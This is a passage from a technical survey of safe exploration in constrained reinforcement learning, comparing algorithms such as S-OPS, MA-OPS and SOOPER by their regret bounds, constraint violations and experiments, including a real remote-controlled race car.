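plus a term of order 1/(τ − c₀)² that hardly grows with K. They assume that the rewards and costs are known, and only the transitions have to be learned. An earlier algorithm by Ghosh and colleagues needed a computation of order K^H, which is 10¹² for the same K and H, and still allowed a total violation of order √K.

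The drawback is a weak bound, larger by a factor of dH² than the one Roknilamouki and colleagues proved for limits on every step. With d = 5, H = 3 and a margin of 0.2, the bound becomes informative only after about 57 million episodes, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

### A better safe policy than the one the learner starts with

All these bounds depend on the margin of the policy that the learner knows, which may be tiny even when much safer policies exist. Zuo and Stradi distinguish this margin, m, from the largest margin that any policy achieves, ρ. In their problem, rewards can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, while the distribution of costs stays fixed.

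Their starting point is S-OPS, an earlier algorithm that really does mix in the safe policy. In each episode it selects a promising candidate and calculates an upper bound U on the candidate's cost. If U exceeds τ, the learner follows the safe policy for the whole episode with probability

(U − τ)/(U − c₀)

and the candidate otherwise. With τ = 0.3, c₀ = 0.2 and U = 0.5, it follows the safe policy two thirds of the time, and the upper bound on the average cost is exactly 0.3. The learner can therefore collect data on a candidate before it knows whether the candidate is safe. But the coin toss is part of the average, so in a third of such episodes it may follow a policy with an expected cost of 0.5. This is the objection to lotteries over treatments again, now for whole episodes.

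Zuo and Stradi first improve the regret bound for S-OPS from √K/m² to √K/m for margins below 1, leaving out the other parameters. Their new algorithm, MA-OPS, uses the same kind of safe exploration to look for a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2, and then runs S-OPS with that policy as the fallback. The search takes about 1/(mρ) episodes, and total regret is of order

√K/ρ + 1/(mρ).

By a rough calculation, the search takes about 1/ρ² + 2/(mρ) episodes. After n plays of candidate policies, the uncertainty about their cost is about 1/√n, so the coin allows one more play every 1 + 1/(m√n) episodes. Finding a margin of ρ takes about 1/ρ² plays, and adding up the waiting times for those plays gives the total. The 2/(mρ) term is larger because m is at most ρ.

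With m = 0.01, ρ = 0.2 and a million episodes, √K/m is 100,000, while the bound for MA-OPS is about 5,500, ignoring constants. Zuo and Stradi also prove a matching lower bound, so no safe algorithm in this setting can improve the dependence on K, m or ρ by more than logarithmic factors. This is consistent with the lower bound of order 1/(τ − c₀)² by Pacchiano and colleagues, because none of the arms that matter in their two problems is safer than the known safe arm, so m and ρ are equal.

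The lower bound relies on rewards that can change arbitrarily. It is still an open question whether √K must be divided by a margin when rewards have a fixed distribution.

### Changing costs and unknown features

If the costs can change arbitrarily too, a policy that is safe in one episode may be unsafe in the next. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) studies this problem in linear MDPs and bounds only the total violation. Its algorithm has regret and total violation of order √K, and needs neither a known safe policy nor the Slater condition. After each episode, the learner sees the complete reward and cost functions, not just their values along its own path. Regret is measured against the best policy that meets the limit in every episode.

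The best earlier rate for linear MDPs with changing rewards, where costs still had a fixed distribution, was K^(3/4). For 10,000 episodes that is 1,000, compared with 100 for √K. Yu and colleagues trace the slower rate to a step that mixed a small amount of another policy into each policy. The mixing stabilises the penalty on cost, but it makes the policies more complicated, so the covering argument must cover many more value functions. Yu and colleagues' algorithm instead stabilises the penalty with an extra term in its update rule.

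The features of a linear MDP may be unknown. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, learn them from data, which requires some random actions that have not passed a safety test. Their bound on total violation, including the violations these actions can cause, grows like K^(7/8). They state that their results do not imply safety in each episode.

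### Neural networks with a cautious policy in reserve

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to robots with continuous states and actions. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on old data. While OptPess-LP and DOPE fix their policy before the episode begins, SOOPER tracks the cost as it accumulates and can switch to the cautious policy at any step.

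Before each action, the learner adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes this action and then follows the cautious policy. If the sum is below the limit, it goes ahead. Suppose the limit is 0.3 and the robot has already incurred 0.1. It can take an action whose estimated remaining cost is 0.15, but if the estimate is 0.25, the cautious policy takes over. (In the theory, later costs count for less than earlier ones.)

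The learner plans its behaviour in a learned model of the robot. A simulated episode ends when the cautious policy would take over, with a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what that policy would collect from there. The learner therefore avoids the switch if it can safely do better. It also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Data from these visits make the model more accurate, which lets the learner go further before switching.

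Wendl and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode with high probability. Regret is of order Γ^(7/2)·√K, where Γ measures how much the data can reveal about the robot's dynamics. The bound is therefore useful only if Γ grows more slowly than K^(1/7). The proof requires known Lipschitz constants and a known bound on the RKHS norm of the dynamics, which Fiedler and colleagues argue engineers rarely have. It also assumes that, from every state, the cautious policy incurs no more cost than the best safe policy.

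The practical version replaces the Gaussian process with several neural networks and uses their disagreement to estimate uncertainty. Wendl and colleagues found this estimate reliable in their tests, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the networks disagree wherever they are wrong.

They first trained cautious policies for five simulated tasks with slightly wrong dynamics, then let each algorithm continue learning with the correct dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training in all five. On each task, its final return was at least as high as that of every other method that stayed within the limit. The comparison included SAILR, which also switches to a backup policy, and two standard methods with no safety guarantee during learning.

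SOOPER also met the limit when swinging up a pole using only small greyscale images, and its return was close to the best possible. In a navigation task, it started from a policy trained on two million recorded steps and outperformed the other methods without exceeding the limit.

The last test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a target behind three tyres without hitting them. The cautious policy came from a physics-based simulator of the car. After training on the real car, SOOPER earned roughly twice as much reward as that policy, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. These results are averages over five repetitions, and the simulated ones average 128 runs at a time, so they test the limit on expected cost that SOOPER is meant to satisfy. They do not show that every run stayed within the limit. Wendl and colleagues leave to future work stricter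 limits on particular states and robots that must learn without being reset between episodes.
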